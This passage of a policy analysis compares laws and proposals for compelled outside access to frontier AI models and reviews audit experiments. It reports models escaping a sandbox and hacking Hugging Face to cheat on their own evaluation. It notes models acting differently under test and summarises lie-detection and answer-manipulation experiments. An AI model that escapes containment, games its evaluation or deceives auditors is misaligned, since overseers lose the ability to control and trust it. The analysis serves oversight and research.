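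Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers, since the bill protects them from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to attract anyone to the work, because insurers would be reluctant to cover a small non-profit against a billion-dollar disaster. But it leaves losing a licence as the main penalty for carelessness, and officials might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three verifiers exist.

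The bill also sets no fixed date for the duty to hire a verifier to begin. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, but no deadline for licensing the first verifier that can take on a client. The duty would begin a year after that first licence.

### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would add federal rules and replace state ones. Section 9 would forbid states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban expressly covers any duty to give access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code for such an audit. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the targets.

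A state probably could not require access for university researchers studying catastrophic risks. Section 9 covers only those risks, however, and it separately preserves state laws that protect minors from harmful AI systems. A state might therefore still be able to require access for research on other subjects, such as how chatbots affect teenagers.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want a single national rule to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. That aim is reasonable, since developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but only 72 hours in Illinois and New York. Illinois's SB 315 already lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state recognises as at least substantially equivalent, including on outside audits. A weak federal rule would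 be dangerous, because Section 9 would keep states from filling the gaps and has no expiry date. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### California and Virginia

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Penalties go up to $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to give auditors access. Both laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment rather than a duty to undergo an audit.

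SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it has broken the law. A company can avoid this risk by promising less. SB 53 also began planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give university researchers enough computing power for large experiments, but would not give them closed models to run on it.

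Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with certifiers and auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those who obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This is closer to a sandbox than to required access, since companies volunteer in return for a legal benefit. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire auditors. Virginia's HB 797, from the 2026 session, also concerned independent verification organisations.

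### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act relies on a public authority rather than the private auditors that the American texts rely on. Three of its articles set out how the Commission, through its AI Office, can examine a general-purpose model.

Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office to send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

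Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents the Act requires developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. A formal request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its own work.

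Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks are those large enough to affect the whole EU market, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, can pose them. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to include model weights, though it doesn't mention them. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

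The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 100 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

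| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: auditor | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill | Law |
| Who must open up | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Developers of general-purpose models |
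| Who gets in | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor the developer hires | A licensed body the developer hires | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints |
| What they may see | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request | Documents, the model and its source code |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
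| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | These articles require no publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2028 | A year after enactment | A year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence | August 2026 |

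The EU has the widest powers and the largest fines, but its articles require the least public disclosure. An AI Office evaluation might catch a serious hazard early and get it corrected without the public being told. The Illinois law is likely to produce public compliance reports that seldom uncover previously unknown hazards.

### Where scholars can get in

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act gives university researchers a way to apply for access, choose a question and publish the answer. Both allow members of the public, including researchers, to report critical safety incidents to the government, but neither helps researchers discover them.

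Scholars can take part indirectly. The FRONTIER Act lets a licensed verifier subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with special expertise, which could be a university laboratory. The laboratory would take on the verifier's confidentiality duties and answer the verifier's question. In the EU, a professor could sit on the scientific panel, whose members can help start an inquiry, or evaluate a model as an appointed expert. The law backs this access, but the Commission appoints these experts and decides whether to act on their requests. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to data, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines and wasn't written for access to model internals.

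The nearest thing to an exception is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and has separate provisions for evaluators before and after release.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They are also excused if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

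Signatories agree that, after releasing a model, they will give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. This includes the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get. Under the code's safe harbour, signatories promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow conditions such as leaving users' data alone. They also agree not to delay publication for more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases.

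An academic could use this provision, and it addresses cost, legal threats and publication, while none of the statutes addresses all three. But it doesn't give researchers a right to access. The company writes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. The access is also meant to help the company monitor systemic risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a researcher who studies how a chatbot responds to lonely teenagers might not qualify. Signing is optional, and a developer that rejects the terms can show another way that it complies with the Act.

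### The first enforcement steps

In May 2026, before its powers began, the Commission had to ask for access. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were travelling to San Francisco to learn more about the model and to ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU.

The case for stronger powers became easier to make in July. According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their own evaluation.

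The Commission made its first formal move in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

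These steps show that officials are willing to use the Act, but not yet that compulsion leads to early detection, because the Commission was responding to incidents the companies had already disclosed. The better test will be whether an information request or an evaluation reveals something a company had missed or withheld.

Staffing may decide that. By Stan's count, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, about one for each company that received a request in August. Just reading replies from 30 companies is a large job, and properly testing a single frontier model can take a team weeks. The Commission can bring in outside experts under Article 92, but it would compete for them with developers that pay far more.

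### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The most important legal dispute so far concerns Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because the agents escaped during tests, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

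Their argument has a sound basis in the text, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and the attack was on another company's live systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission has a stronger reply in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The reply works best when the model was already on sale, because the developer then plainly had duties under the Act, and is weaker for a model the company has never released.

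If the exemption is read broadly, the AI Office could not demand access to a model before its release, or to models that a company keeps for its own research. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by expressly covering internal use.

### Where the companies and their critics stand

OpenAI has argued that voluntary cooperation should count as compliance. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposing that the state treat developers as meeting its rules if they signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would similarly accept a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's code, or an agreement that lets a federal agency use the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation.

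This approach would give developers a reason to admit government testers without ordering them to, and would spare developers from repeating the same work for every state. But the developer negotiates the terms of access, and a state that accepts the agreement can't easily object if those terms are poor. Only the agency gets access, so scholars gain nothing directly.

Anthropic has been more willing to support legislation. It endorsed SB 53 before California adopted it, and in 2026 it circulated its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and would override some state laws. Anthropic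 said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, and on emergency powers they are right. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first, and the developer would then have to challenge the order. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court while the model stayed in use. Even a few days' delay could matter if officials believe a risk is imminent. Anthropic could fairly answer that a power to shut down a company's main product on a preliminary finding is open to political abuse, and that a judge is a sensible safeguard.

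The lack of licensing is harder to judge. Small research groups could work as evaluators without the Commerce Department's approval, so the supply of evaluators might grow faster. But the government would not be able to check that an evaluator is competent and independent before the developer hires it.

Advocates haven't been satisfied with the congressional proposals either. Roll Call reported that when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

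## Theoretical arguments for and against compulsion

Laws that compel access are based on the assumption that developers would otherwise show outsiders too little. Economists have a well-known reason to doubt this, which is that under certain conditions buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of bad quality, so sellers disclose everything without being required to. Much of the case for compulsion depends on whether those conditions hold for AI.

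### Why silence might be enough

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and assumes anything missing is bad news. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

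Suppose that AI models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay a dollar per point. If no developer publishes a score, buyers assume 50, so every developer whose model scores above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the unpublished scores are between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so developers with scores above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst model's score is unpublished. Economists call this process unravelling.

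Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If proving a score costs $10, a developer with score *t*, the best of those still silent, earns *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by keeping quiet. These are equal when *t* is 20, so the bottom fifth stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research behind this result and lists eight assumptions that full unravelling needs, several of which are doubtful for frontier models.

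The theory assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. But a developer can't disclose a hazard it hasn't found, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. This is the best reason to require access as well as disclosure, because tests by outsiders might find hazards that the developer missed.

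Buyers must also be willing to pay for more safety. A firm that buys a coding assistant bears little of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it has little reason to pay extra to prevent that. Developers may also fear that frank disclosure would put buyers off the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this fear to explain why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes kept quiet about long-term damage.

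In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, but outsiders cannot check such a claim against an AI developer's internal test results. In a second version, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A customer who compares AI models by a page of benchmark scores is in much the same position.

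People also seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 422 people play a game in which a sender saw a secret number and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Over 45 rounds, receivers who never learned the hidden numbers remained too trusting, and showing them statistics late in the game on how often senders disclosed each number didn't help. Full disclosure emerged slowly, and only when receivers learned the true number after every round. The journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), adds that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average; they hid low numbers because doing so raised their earnings.

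A bank negotiating with OpenAI is in a different position from a player in a laboratory game. Large customers have lawyers and engineers, and they could refuse to buy an unaudited model. But they would ask about the risks to themselves, and they rarely find out later what a developer withheld. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures to reduce them, which suggests that unravelling was far from complete.

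Incomplete disclosure doesn't by itself justify a mandate. Dranove and Jin note that if developers stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, society loses more than it gains by forcing them to disclose. The case for compulsion is stronger when the developer doesn't know about the hazard or when the hazard would harm people other than its customers.

### Who volunteers

Supporters of required access also argue that the companies with the most to hide will stay out of a voluntary scheme. This assumes that a company has some idea of how its model would fare, that bad findings would hurt it, and that it loses little by staying out.

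Suppose ten frontier models each contain the same number of hazards. Two enter a sandbox, where testing finds 60% of their hazards, or 12% of the hazards in all ten models (0.2 × 0.6). If a law instead opened all ten models to examiners who found only 40% of the hazards in each, they would find 40% overall. The mandate would find more hazards than the sandbox as long as examiners found more than 12% of the hazards in each model.

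The example so far assumes nothing about concealment. If the two volunteers are safer than average and account for only 10% of all hazards, the sandbox finds just 6% of the total.

Other assumptions favour the sandbox:

| Change to the example | Sandbox finds | Required access finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 40% |
| Seven of the ten models enter the sandbox | 42% | 40% |
| The two volunteers contain 70% of all hazards | 42% | 40% |
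| The law reaches only eight of the ten models | 12% | 32% |
| Companies cooperate less, and examiners find 10% in each model | 12% | 10% |
| Both schemes have the same ten weeks of expert time | 12% | 17% |
| The same, but the first week on each model goes on preparation | 12% | 0% |

In the last two rows, a single expert team spends five weeks on each of two models in the sandbox, or one week on each of ten under the mandate. If the team has the same chance each week of finding any hazard that remains, a 60% success rate over five weeks implies about 17% for a single week. Under that assumption, one week on every model does slightly better than five weeks on two. But the team finds nothing in one-week visits if it needs the first week to build its tests, and evaluators already complain that a week is too short.

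A regulator that can compel access could still spend all ten weeks on two models, as the sandbox does, and could choose the two that look most dangerous. With the same staff, a mandate should therefore do at least as well as a sandbox unless compulsion makes each examination less productive, as it might if engineers stop volunteering what they know. This possible loss of candour is a stronger objection to a mandate than the shortage of staff.

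The guess that two models in ten would participate is also pessimistic. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists voluntary testing agreements between the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If most leading developers already take part, a mandate adds less coverage. It would still add the permanence that voluntary review lacks, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way.

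Mandates also have gaps. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, notes that a company could escape the licensed verifier because it has little revenue, even if it spends far more than $10 billion on AI. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, although better methods may let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

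### More examiners

Three teams may find a hazard that one team would miss. If each has a 0.3 chance of finding it and they work independently, all three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, so at least one finds it with probability of about 0.66. If they use the same methods and always succeed or fail together, that probability is only 0.3.

Real teams would probably fall between these cases, even if they never spoke to each other, because some hazards are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all hazards are easy and half are hard, and each team has a 0.55 probability of finding any easy one and a 0.05 probability of finding any hard one. The average is still 0.3, but three teams together would find only about 53% of hazards, including 91% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones. A fourth team with the same training would mostly rediscover easy ones.

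The case for outside evaluation rests more on the variety of evaluators than on their number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that independent evaluators offer both, since thousands of people are willing to test models and they come from more places and disciplines than a developer's staff. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares this to computer security, where people have long argued that "many eyes" find more flaws.

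A developer could hire three evaluators without any law, but it will probably buy less testing than would be best for everyone. The California report notes that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) often works on other companies' models too. The developer that pays to find one therefore shares the benefit with its rivals. A mandate could correct the shortfall in testing, provided the findings reach those rivals.

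More examiners also raise more false alarms. If each of three teams has a 10% chance of reporting a danger that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report is 27%. Checking these reports takes experts away from looking for real hazards. The calculation also doesn't show that deeper access would raise a team's chance above 0.3, which only experiments can establish.

### Theft, leaks and trade secrets

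The same multiplication that favours having many examiners also raises the risk of a leak. If 20 institutions can each reach a model's weights and each has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. These figures are also invented. A leak matters because a stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, identifies three main risks of access. Researchers may face legal claims, companies may lose trade secrets or control over misuse, and examiners may see individuals' private data. It recommends vetting and monitoring researchers. Controlled interfaces would reduce these risks, and most research questions don't require a copy of the weights.

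The organisation ARC told NTIA that auditors need resources to simulate what a thief could do with a stolen model. Such tests require deep access, which makes theft more likely if handled carelessly. This is a good reason to limit the tests to a few secure places, but it doesn't justify refusing simpler access to everyone else.

American developers could also challenge compelled access in court. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's power to disclose companies' pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Lawfare reports that scholars disagreed about the decision but the Court still cites it favourably. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the protection of secrets given to an agency depends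 on specific assurances of confidentiality and on the context. A statute that states from the start what officials may share should therefore be easier to defend than one that promises secrecy and later withdraws the promise.

xAI has already used the argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data in 12 categories. Mondaq reports that the company calls this an uncompensated taking of its trade secrets. It also objects to being forced to speak, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. The court denied its request for a preliminary injunction, report Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. That is an encouraging sign for legislators, but it doesn't settle the constitutional question.

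Required access differs from AB 2013 in two ways. First, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions. Model weights and training methods are closer to the former, so a developer would have a better claim to secrecy than xAI has. Second, researchers can examine a secret without publishing it. Legal Era's *Steering Emerging Growth in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* describes a court that relied on Monsanto for the rule that owners lose their right to a secret when they disclose it to people with no duty to protect it. Access under a duty of confidentiality would avoid that loss. A law could forbid researchers to publish the weights or training methods while protecting their right to publish the hazards they find.

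Kapczynski criticises the legal objection more broadly in the *UC Davis Law Review*. She argues that companies can now claim almost any confidential information as a trade secret, and that constitutional protection for those claims threatens ordinary disclosure rules, such as those on cigarette ingredients and drug prices. Her criticism is persuasive as policy, but a legislature still has to write laws that the current courts will uphold.

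### Too few experts and misleading results

A right of access is of little use if nobody competent can exercise it. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million a year. More money might not be enough, because experts still lack agreed ways to measure some of the hazards. Khan (2026) gives loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) as examples in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of an OpenAI policy proposal.

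King expects that, under a mandate, former company engineers and insurance specialists would set up verification firms to meet the new demand. That seems plausible within a few years. In the meantime, Khan's concern about sequence is serious. If Congress removes state laws before the federal examiners and their methods exist, there will be a period with no working rules.

A mandate may also make people feel safer than they are. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses disclosure rules that are easy to adopt but give consumers no protection they can act on. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can have the same weakness if the claims they check are trivial.

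Even an honest examination justifies only modest confidence that a model is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious hazard and examiners find 40% of these hazards, with no false alarms. They identify eight dangerous models and give the other 92 a clean report, but 12 of those 92 (13%) are also dangerous. A clean report therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 13%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If customers or officials treat it as proof and relax their own precautions, the examination could do net harm. A sandbox's exit report could mislead people in the same way, so this objection applies to how results are reported, whether or not testing is compulsory.

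The risk that developers will tune models to known tests has parallels in other industries. Dranove and Jin cite hospital report cards that encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and theoretical work in which firms improve the qualities they must disclose while neglecting the rest. A fixed official test of AI models would likewise encourage developers to improve what it measures and neglect the rest. Examiners can reduce this risk by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. Independent researchers who choose their own questions would help even more, because developers can't prepare for those questions in advance.

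### Candour, small firms and politics

A company that must hand over every bad result may stop looking for them. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. A developer might likewise run fewer tests or avoid recording concerns in email. This could badly hurt early detection of problems, because the developer's own staff know the model best and see it first.

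The objection is strongest against a law that only requires disclosure. Required access lets outsiders run tests that the company avoided, and a law can also set a minimum amount of internal testing. A voluntary regime also does not guarantee that companies will be candid with the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco and oil companies publicly stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed serious harm. Still, a legislature would be wise to protect engineers who report faults promptly and to reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

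Examinations also cost smaller companies proportionately more. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.1% from one with $5 billion. Khan describes such requirements as a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier tier. High thresholds avoid most of this problem, and public funding for examiners would reduce it further. Exempting all small companies would be a mistake if one of them trained a model as dangerous as those of the leading companies.

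Finally, a government could use access to punish companies it dislikes. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton writes that the directive followed a call from another company that had found a jailbreak, rather than any systematic evaluation. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, but it faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton doesn't establish a political motive, but the episode shows why a developer might fear giving officials a permanent right of access.

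Sexton draws the opposite conclusion and argues for mandatory vetting under published rules. Officials can evidently already stop a model, and a statute could at least require evidence and equal treatment. It would protect developers only if they could challenge decisions quickly and if people other than officials could see the evidence.

### Between a sandbox and a mandate

Several proposals try to keep the coverage of a mandate while reducing these drawbacks. In an early one, a comment to NTIA, researchers at Stanford HAI and Princeton wanted public evaluations to cover closed models as well as open ones (Stanford HAI, 2023). NTIA summarises their access proposal as mandated researcher access, mediated by the provider's consent and perhaps "in the form of a sandbox".

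A law that mandates access but makes it depend on the company's consent may contradict itself, depending largely on what the company can refuse. Access remains voluntary if the company can reject any researcher for any reason, but it is still a legal duty if the company can only negotiate matters such as timing and confidentiality. Such a law would need to specify what the company can refuse and name someone to settle disputes.

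Governments could also require developers to make their models available inside a secure government-run facility. Researchers would work there or connect through a controlled interface, and staff would check the results for anything dangerous before releasing them. GovAI, a research organisation, proposed a milder version to NTIA, in which a secure research interface would give more trusted users more access and connect to the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme. One well-guarded site should leak less often than 20 university laboratories, and small research groups would not need their own computers.

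Researchers would depend on the government, and the officials who control the building could turn away critics or delay their findings. An independent board could instead decide whom to admit and what to publish. A site that held several companies' weights would also attract highly skilled thieves. Hatheway would rather fund a network of institutes at universities and non-profits. A network would be harder for any administration to control, but it would create more places to defend.

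The FRONTIER Act is narrower and gives full access only to licensed verifiers. This limits leaks and makes competence easier to check, but it gives up most of the benefit of many examiners, since each developer would normally face one verifier at a time. Developers also pay their verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest that competition between verifiers may not cure. Dranove and Jin describe models in which having several certifiers encourages sellers to shop for the most generous one. They also mention a practical remedy used in vehicle testing, where many local authorities check smog inspectors anonymously. A regulator could similarly give a verifier an AI model with a planted fault and see whether the verifier reports it.

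A legislature could also require every frontier developer to complete a supervised test in a sandbox before releasing a new model, which would remove the selection problem. Even developers have moved in this direction. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. Khan points out that CAISI could not block the model under this plan, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore delay a dangerous model but not prevent its release. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

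A power to block release gives the test more force, but it also makes delay more damaging and political pressure more tempting. Sexton worries that a government agency might take years over decisions that developers now make in months, and suggests giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure a new model first, so they can use it to repair their systems while examiners continue their work. A condition of release would not cover models kept inside the company unless the law also applied to internal use.

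## Experiments on access and detection

How much a mandate could achieve depends on what examiners can detect with the access they get, which researchers have begun to measure. They plant a fault in a model, or pick a property whose true value they already know, then give auditors different kinds of access and count what the auditors find. Deep access has helped greatly with some faults and hardly at all with others, and in a few tests auditors did worse with it.

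The debate started with arguments rather than measurements. In June 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against purely black-box audits at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, gave two further reasons to value black-box access: an auditor can query any kind of model in the same way, and the answers are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The second reason fails if the developer tampers with the answers or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The paper left open when an auditor needs more than queries.

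### Access, data and computing power on one grid

Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the question with two colleagues in November 2026 in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They point out that the debate over access neglects data and computing power, which auditors also need. Their experiments vary all three together.

The researchers start with a property they can measure exactly, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people. As a stand-in for the auditor, they use a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor is allowed to see and outputs a verdict. They train the probe on examples with known answers and score it on new ones.

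Next, the researchers vary access, data and computing power in a grid. The lowest level of access includes only the model's final output. Higher levels add the score or probabilities behind that output, then the hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measure data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. For each language model, they train a new probe for each of the 280 combinations and repeat each one 64 times with different random choices.

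Finally, they draw lines joining the combinations of resources that perform equally well, like contour lines on a map. If the same line passes through little access with many queries and deep access with few queries, an auditor can trade access for queries. A resource is useless for the task if adding more of it never improves performance.

The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate how well a real auditor would do with only one attempt. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. "Computing power" is also a narrow measure here, because it excludes the large automated searches that a well-funded auditor could run against a model.

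### Estimating unfairness

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data and adjusted the training so the gaps varied widely. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's answers.

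More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is expected, because the gap is by definition a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who has the outputs has the right kind of evidence and mostly needs more of it. With 50 people in each group and approval rates near one half, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.1. To reduce that to 0.01, an auditor needs 100 times as many people, or 10,000 in total.

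*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested an auditor that chooses each batch of queries based on earlier answers. In audits of hate-speech detection and of guessing people's professions from their biographies, it needed substantially fewer queries than the alternatives to reach the same accuracy.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows theoretically that an auditor who can only draw random records from a population needs on the order of 1/*g*² records, where *g* is the smallest difference the audit must detect. If the auditor can instead control the random numbers that go into a generator of such records, the audit needs on the order of 1/*g* calls to the generator. For *g* = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that means 100 calls instead of 10,000 records. The extra access is to the source of the test data, which a developer may find easier to share than the model's internals.

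### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers. They made the cheating hard to spot by taking each substitute response from an input much like the auditor's, for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. This measure, known as AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A probe that received only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made, because a bare "yes" does not show what input produced it.

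Access then made a clear difference. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the model's raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

Even with these gains, the average score is only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The result also depends on how skillfully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes in a cruder way, the raw score alone identified the substitutes almost perfectly. They also assumed that the cheating developer would hand over genuine internal data for the wrong input. They expect many layers to be harder to fake than one answer, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

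An auditor who can run the model independently has the simpler remedy of repeating the query and comparing the answers. The experiment therefore gives legislators at least as much reason to let auditors control where the test runs as to give them a right to see hidden layers.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models judged whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." They received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

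The average scores for the four models, with the largest probe, were:

| What the probe receives | 100 labelled replies | 3,000 labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
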